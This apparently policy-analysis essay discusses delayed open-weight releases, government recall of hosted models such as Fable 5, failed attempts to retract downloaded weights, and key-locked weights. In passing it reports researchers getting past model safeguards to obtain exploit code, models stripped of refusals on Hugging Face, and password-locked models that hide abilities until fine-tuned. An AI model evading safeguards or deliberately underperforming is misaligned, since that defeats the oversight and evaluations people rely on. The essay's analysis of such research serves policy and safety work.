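### What GLM-5.3's two weeks bought

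Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights on August 28. During those two weeks, anyone could use the hosted model through Z.ai's API or a subscription starting at $18 a month. Z.ai limited only the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. The delay therefore kept people from altering the model or running it privately, but most could still use it.

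SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects by the time of the announcement. Axios says that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them as high or critical, including some in the core of the Linux operating system, and that it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Neither report gives the number of flaws fixed. Even if patches took only two weeks on average, as in Glasswing, many would have become available only around the day the weights came out, too late for most users to install them by then.

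Z.ai also said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Its download page for GLM-5.3 gives performance scores but no safety test results, so outsiders can't tell what changed. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues could still bypass the model's safeguards in most attempts.

The licence added little protection against attackers. According to IT之家, it requires a security review only for companies that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. These are a few giant cloud companies, which are not the users people worry about most.

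The delay may have helped in less visible ways. It gave defenders advance notice, and the selected partners may have found problems that Z.ai hasn't described. It also came after four months of work by Glasswing's partners, so some of the most important software was already more secure. But Z.ai had announced an approximate publication date before it finished its tests, and it kept to that date. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nothing Z.ai has published suggests that it changed its schedule because of the warning or any test result.

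### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued in 2025 that reproducing a given capability keeps getting cheaper, so preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls, and she wanted governments to use the buffer to prepare. A commentary in Lawfare makes a similar argument about hacking, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to put more effort into securing computer systems.

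The buffer is much the same as the capability lag, which for hacking is months, but Toner's term emphasises that people have to use the time. Glasswing's partners used part of their buffer to repair software. Most other organisations couldn't use Mythos Preview, but they could still install updates faster, tighten their settings and look for flaws with weaker models.

The buffer starts when the capability first exists, which may be before the public hears about it. A developer that keeps a dangerous capability secret for two months may therefore use up much of everyone else's time to prepare. If the first model with a capability is open-weight, there is no buffer unless its developer creates one by testing the model and offering hosted access before releasing the weights.

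A buffer also helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, even if many owners are slow to install it. Developing and producing a new vaccine usually takes much longer than the lags in the hacking tests, so a few months might be enough for the first steps but not for the whole defence.

### Opening access as evidence comes in

Z.ai set a time for its release in advance. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines proposes that each step should depend on evidence. At every stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and what it learned there would inform the next choice. The company suggests several forms of access before full release:

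- hosted access for defenders, so that they can find and repair weaknesses
- hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders, so that they can build their own protective tools
- access to the model's internal workings for vetted safety researchers
- monitored access for the public, which can reveal how people try to misuse the model

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model while the provider can still watch for misuse and end access. Users get many of the benefits of open weights, and the winners of a US government AI cybersecurity contest used a fine-tuned model to find and fix flaws. Hosted fine-tuning also makes more misuse possible than ordinary hosted access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it, but this middle stage seems useful whoever provides it.

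Thinking Machines doesn't assume that every model will reach the last stage, but it hasn't yet specified what evidence a developer needs before moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without such a standard, a developer can call almost any result encouraging if it wants to publish, or always ask for more tests if it prefers to keep its customers.

The proposal also remains untested on a frontier model. Inkling was weaker than models people could already download, so its release provides no evidence of how the company would handle a model that could do something new and dangerous.

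Commey is more concrete about what to measure. A defender-first window should depend on tested patches, the number of systems protected, how much of the open-source software they rely on has been covered, and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise install the protection. The developer should also reconsider its decision if an equivalent foreign model appears, running the model becomes much cheaper, or defenders fail to deliver what they promised.

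### Small defenders and chosen firms

Any programme for selected defenders leaves most defenders out. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools.

Comparing these numbers understates Glasswing's reach, because one software maker can protect all its customers with a single patch. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But these patches don't help a small hospital if its weakness is a badly configured server or a program written by a local contractor. Commey assumes that a selected group gives defenders 48 percent of the reach that open weights would. This figure is a guess, and a lower one would weaken the case for the window.

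A developer can give more defenders access, and hosting the model makes this safer because the host can close a stolen account. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with a separate programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Such a system can admit many more people than a list of partners can, though someone still has to check who they are.

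The firms that go first also gain an advantage over their competitors. Cisco, a Glasswing partner that sells security products, could use Mythos Preview while many smaller rivals could not. The developer benefits too. Commey notes that a company that controls access to its model keeps its subscription income, usage data and customers' dependence, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. It may therefore restrict access for too long. A company that profits when others build on its open model has the opposite incentive and may publish too soon.

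These conflicts of interest are a reason to let someone other than the developer help decide who goes first. On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks flaws found with AI and passes them on to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It could let organisations benefit from a powerful model without having access to it. But the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

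### Dates and conditions

If a developer fixes its release date in advance, the defences may not be ready by then. At Commey's starting deployment rate, more than nine-tenths of the work would be unfinished at the end of a two-week window. But a fixed date lets defenders plan around it and prevents the developer from repeatedly postponing the release to protect its business.

Making release depend on a condition can also delay it too long. Suppose a developer had promised in November to withhold its weights until maintainers had fixed half of the 7,349 flaws that Anthropic had made public. At the pace recorded since September, those fixes would take nearly 40 years. The record misses some fixes, but the condition would be unreasonable even if the true pace were ten times as fast.

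A release condition covering only the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software would be easier to meet. It should count fixes only once they are installed. Once someone else publishes an equivalent model, further waiting may mostly delay the defenders who were not in the first group given access.

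## What can recall mean for a model that has been copied?

A developer may discover after releasing a model that it should have waited longer. If the model is hosted, the developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### A recall that worked

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. That evening, a script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and Willison published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The model answered at 9:57 p.m., but about a minute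 later the script got an error message recommending an older model. Anthropic had cut off this account 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's side as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it. Sacks considered the problem grave and said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

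Anthropic disputed the order the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the technique narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. But if it is correct, the order withdrew two models while the capability that had caused the alarm remained available in others, and nobody could have switched off the downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7.

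The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers got the model back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, joint research and work on a common industry standard. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had met the government's concerns.

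Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could carry out the repair as well as the shutdown. It could put the new filter in front of every user at once, and it had been keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. But the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did, and the shutdown took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defence.

### A power with few rules

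A government that can recall a dangerous model in an evening can also abuse that power. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the military's use of its models, and that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

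Other evidence fits a real security concern. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request (Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), and the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. The government may still have had mixed motives, and the process would not have revealed them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Members of both parties questioned how the agency was using its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

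The legal basis is also uncertain. The order relied on export law, but a person who uses a hosted model never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the model's replies as a release of its technology. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit produced no ruling on whether the government could issue such an order again.

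Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that the government should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. These would be useful for hosted models. The harder problem with published weights is that even a lawful, fair and well-founded order can leave the copies running.

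### Four attempts to take weights back

On March 3, 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model by posting a link to them on the message board 4chan. People downloaded them through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Later that month Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, and GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights. By then a programmer had written software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. The leaked copies stayed in circulation, although honest users had less reason to want them after Meta published Llama 2 that July.

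Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model its researchers published in April 2024. Android Authority reported that they deleted it within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded copies to the same two sites Microsoft had removed it from. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

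OctoAI, a commercial host, had also put WizardLM-2 online and kept offering it after the withdrawal. Customers could find it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft could do little legally to object, because it had published the model under the Apache licence, which grants irrevocable copyright permission.

In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech. In early September it closed the project's page, saying people had used the software in ways it hadn't intended, and removed the largest version from Hugging Face. Microsoft said it would keep the page closed until it was confident that such use was no longer possible. It could never meet that condition for copies people had already downloaded. Users posted the code and the large version again within days, and a smaller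 version stayed on Microsoft's Hugging Face page.

Microsoft did the same in July 2026 with Mage-Flow, a group of models that create and edit images. The technology site 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* describes users sharing mirrors and advising each other to back up the remaining code. Mage-Flow has only 4 billion weights, so a person with a copy can usually run it on a good home computer.

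Speed didn't help Microsoft more because a single downloader can put a file back online. If 100 people download a file and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reposting it, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Asking people to delete their copies has the same problem. If 100,000 people had a model and 99.9 percent complied, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be copied to replace the rest. The US government faced this problem too when it closed its website of captured Iraqi documents.

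These four cases may make withdrawal look more hopeless than it is. People noticed them because the models were popular. An obscure model that its developer deletes after an hour might disappear without anyone writing about it. Also, nobody thought any of the four could help kill thousands of people. Hugging Face would probably try much harder to remove a model that could, and fewer people would want to repost it under their own names. Copies would then be harder to find, but the people still looking for them would be a more worrying group.

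### What the law can order

Under the European Union's AI Act, withdrawal means measures to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means measures that aim to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have received it. Because the Act defines both by their purpose, a provider could carry out a "recall" in the legal sense while many copies keep working.

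The definitions cover AI systems, which are finished products, but Article 93 of the Act uses the same words for general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that don't comply, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that had published weights could respond by taking down its own files, warning known customers and ending support. But Article 93 is directed at the provider, which can't retrieve copies that other people have already downloaded.

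US regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models, and some of those orders probably removed the copies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images of its shoppers and to instruct outside companies that had received the images to do the same. These orders were practical because the companies held the models privately and knew whom they had dealt with, whereas a developer that has published weights has no list of everyone who holds a copy.

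California's legislature tried to require an off switch in advance with a bill called SB 1047. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes protests from companies that feared the bill would prevent Meta and others from offering open models. The final version required developers to be able to shut down only training runs and the copies and altered versions they controlled. An open-weight developer could therefore comply, but the clause did not cover downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

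The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, raises the same difficulty. The largest developers would have to keep a working means of shutting down or containing their most powerful AI systems (Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If this duty covered downloaded copies, it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of those systems; otherwise, it would affect open-weight models as little as California's clause does.

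The US export rules make an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, as Harvard Law Review points out, so the government has a stronger case for stopping a company from publishing its weights than for controlling them afterwards. Rozenshtein calls weights, rather than hosted access, the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a rule that would have put some weights on the control list.

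### Making a copied model harder to use

Governments and companies can still make a published model harder to find, run or profit from, and they can protect its likely targets. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Measure | Whom it affects most | What happens to copies |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting by download sites | Casual users | The site's own copy goes; others remain |
| Blocking by companies that run models for others | People without their own hardware | The company may delete its copy |
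| Limits on computing power | Users of very large models | None |
| Export controls on chips and services | Foreign users who depend on US suppliers | None |
| Liability | Companies with assets and a reputation | Some companies delete theirs |
| Better replacements | Honest users | People may discard old copies |
| Repairing the systems at risk | Everyone who would attack them | None |

Sites can delist a model easily, but they do so unevenly. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same person's other versions without refusals were still there. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Its policy bans models designed for breaking into systems, but removing a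 model's refusals doesn't prove that this was the purpose. The site has also been inconsistent with political content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that it took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up equivalents for Joe Biden.

The security expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is different. Delisting would therefore do most against opportunistic attackers, who mattered a great deal in Commey's calculations. A US order requiring Hugging Face, an American company, to delist models would also affect Chinese ones, which an order to American developers wouldn't. Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face's downloads in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). People could still turn to sites outside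 US control, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

A recall of a large model would work better through the companies that run it for paying customers, since few people can run something like Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves. Such a company knows which models it offers and can stop offering one within a day. A cloud company that rents out bare machines would find this much harder, because it doesn't normally see what its customers run. Searching for a banned model by name would also miss some copies, as OctoAI's choice of name for WizardLM-2 shows. The cloud company could compare the numbers in a customer's file with the banned weights, but only by inspecting private machines, and privacy is one of the main reasons people choose open models.

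Limits on computing power avoid this problem because a supplier can check how many processors a customer wants without knowing what they are for. But the limits restrict harmless models as well as dangerous ones. They would also have little effect on small models like Mage-Flow, or on people who already own the hardware. The lawyer Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most plausible chokepoints are chips and rented computing. Controls on them will become less useful if developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models.

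Fear of liability can lead a bank or a software company to stop using a model after its developer warns of a serious fault, because continuing would look careless in court, but an anonymous criminal does not have that worry. A better replacement also attracts the users who were least likely to cause harm, since an attacker who likes the old version has no reason to switch. Replacement is still worthwhile when the fault harms the user, as when a model gives bad medical advice, because then the user wants the fix.

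Repairing the systems at risk is the only measure in the table that works against somebody who has a copy, the hardware to run it and no fear of the law. A patched browser resists an exploit whether the attacker got it from GLM-5.3 or wrote it by hand. Banks can stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity, which makes every imitation less useful, including those from VibeVoice. But repair is the slowest measure where it depends on volunteers or on millions of owners installing an update, and some targets, like the human immune system, can't be patched.

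### Weights that need a key

Some researchers have tried to build an off switch into the weights, so that a model works only for people who have a key. A developer could then let anyone download the file, and could stop issuing keys if the model turned out to be dangerous. This would disable the copies without anyone having to find them.

The simplest approach is to train a model to do badly unless the request contains a password. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models like this to study how well testers can bring out hidden abilities. They found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the locked ability in full, and that training on one locked skill could unlock others. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, so a password would protect an open-weight model about as poorly as refusal training does.

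A stronger approach makes the weights depend on a secret key. In 2020 Abhishek Chakraborty and colleagues trained image-recognition models together with a key stored inside an approved chip. Without the key, the models' accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points, and the lock withstood the fine-tuning attack they tried. However, these models were small. If every approved chip contains the same key, extracting it from one chip unlocks the model for everybody, which would matter more for a valuable model. The developer also can't take the key back from people who already own the chip, so the method restricts who can use a model but doesn't let the developer recall it.

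Encryption comes closer to a real recall. The user downloads an encrypted file, and the chip proves to the developer's server that it is an approved type of chip running approved software. The server then sends a key, and the chip unlocks the weights in protected memory that the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia already sells data-centre processors with this kind of protection. A developer could require a new key every day and stop sending keys when it wanted to recall the model.

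This works only while the protected memory stays protected on every machine. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are genuine. They could also use this to undermine Nvidia's protections. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud customer doesn't have but the owner of a private server does. If one owner succeeded, they could publish the unlocked weights, and the developer would be unable to recall them, as Microsoft was with WizardLM-2. DVD encryption failed in a similar way in 1999, when programmers broke it after finding a key in a software player.

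Even a lock that nobody could break would remove much of what people want from open weights. Researchers couldn't study the model's internal workings, and customers would need the developer's permission every day, so they could lose the model overnight as Fable 5's users did. Such a locked model is in effect hosted on the customer's hardware. This may still be a good option for a model too risky to publish, because a hospital, for example, could keep its patients' records on its own machines while the developer could still end access.

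### How good would a recall have to be?

None of these measures removes every copy of a published model. Delisting and deletion orders can remove copies held by identifiable companies. Encryption might disable copies if nobody broke it, and the remaining measures reduce use or harm. A partial recall could still change the decision to publish if it prevented enough harm.

The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much is enough. Publishing at once was worth 5 without any recall and 11.5 with a perfect one, while waiting for a perfect test was worth 9. Suppose that use during the first period reveals whether the model is dangerous, and that the recall then prevents a share *h* of the second period's harm but also a share *b* of the honest use. Publishing at once is worth

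11.5 + 0.1 × [10(1 − *b*) − 75(1 − *h*)]

If the recall stops 80 percent of honest use, the results are:

| Share of harm prevented | Value of publishing at once |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7 |
| 40% | 7.2 |
| 60% | 8.7 |
| 80% | 10.2 |

Publishing first would be as good as waiting only if the recall prevented about 64 percent of the harm. If it prevented less than about 11 percent, it would not be worth attempting, because the lost benefits would outweigh the harm avoided. These figures are based on invented benefits and harms, but they show that a recall can be worth attempting after a mistake even if it isn't effective enough to justify taking the risk in advance.

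Whether a real recall could reach 64 percent depends on who does the damage. Delisting and blocking might come close if most of it comes from opportunists using hosted copies, but would fall far short if most of it comes from a few capable groups with their own hardware. Repairing the targets needs to prevent only about 53 percent, because it doesn't take the model away from honest users. Defenders can also start repairs before the weights are public, while the developer still controls who can use the model.
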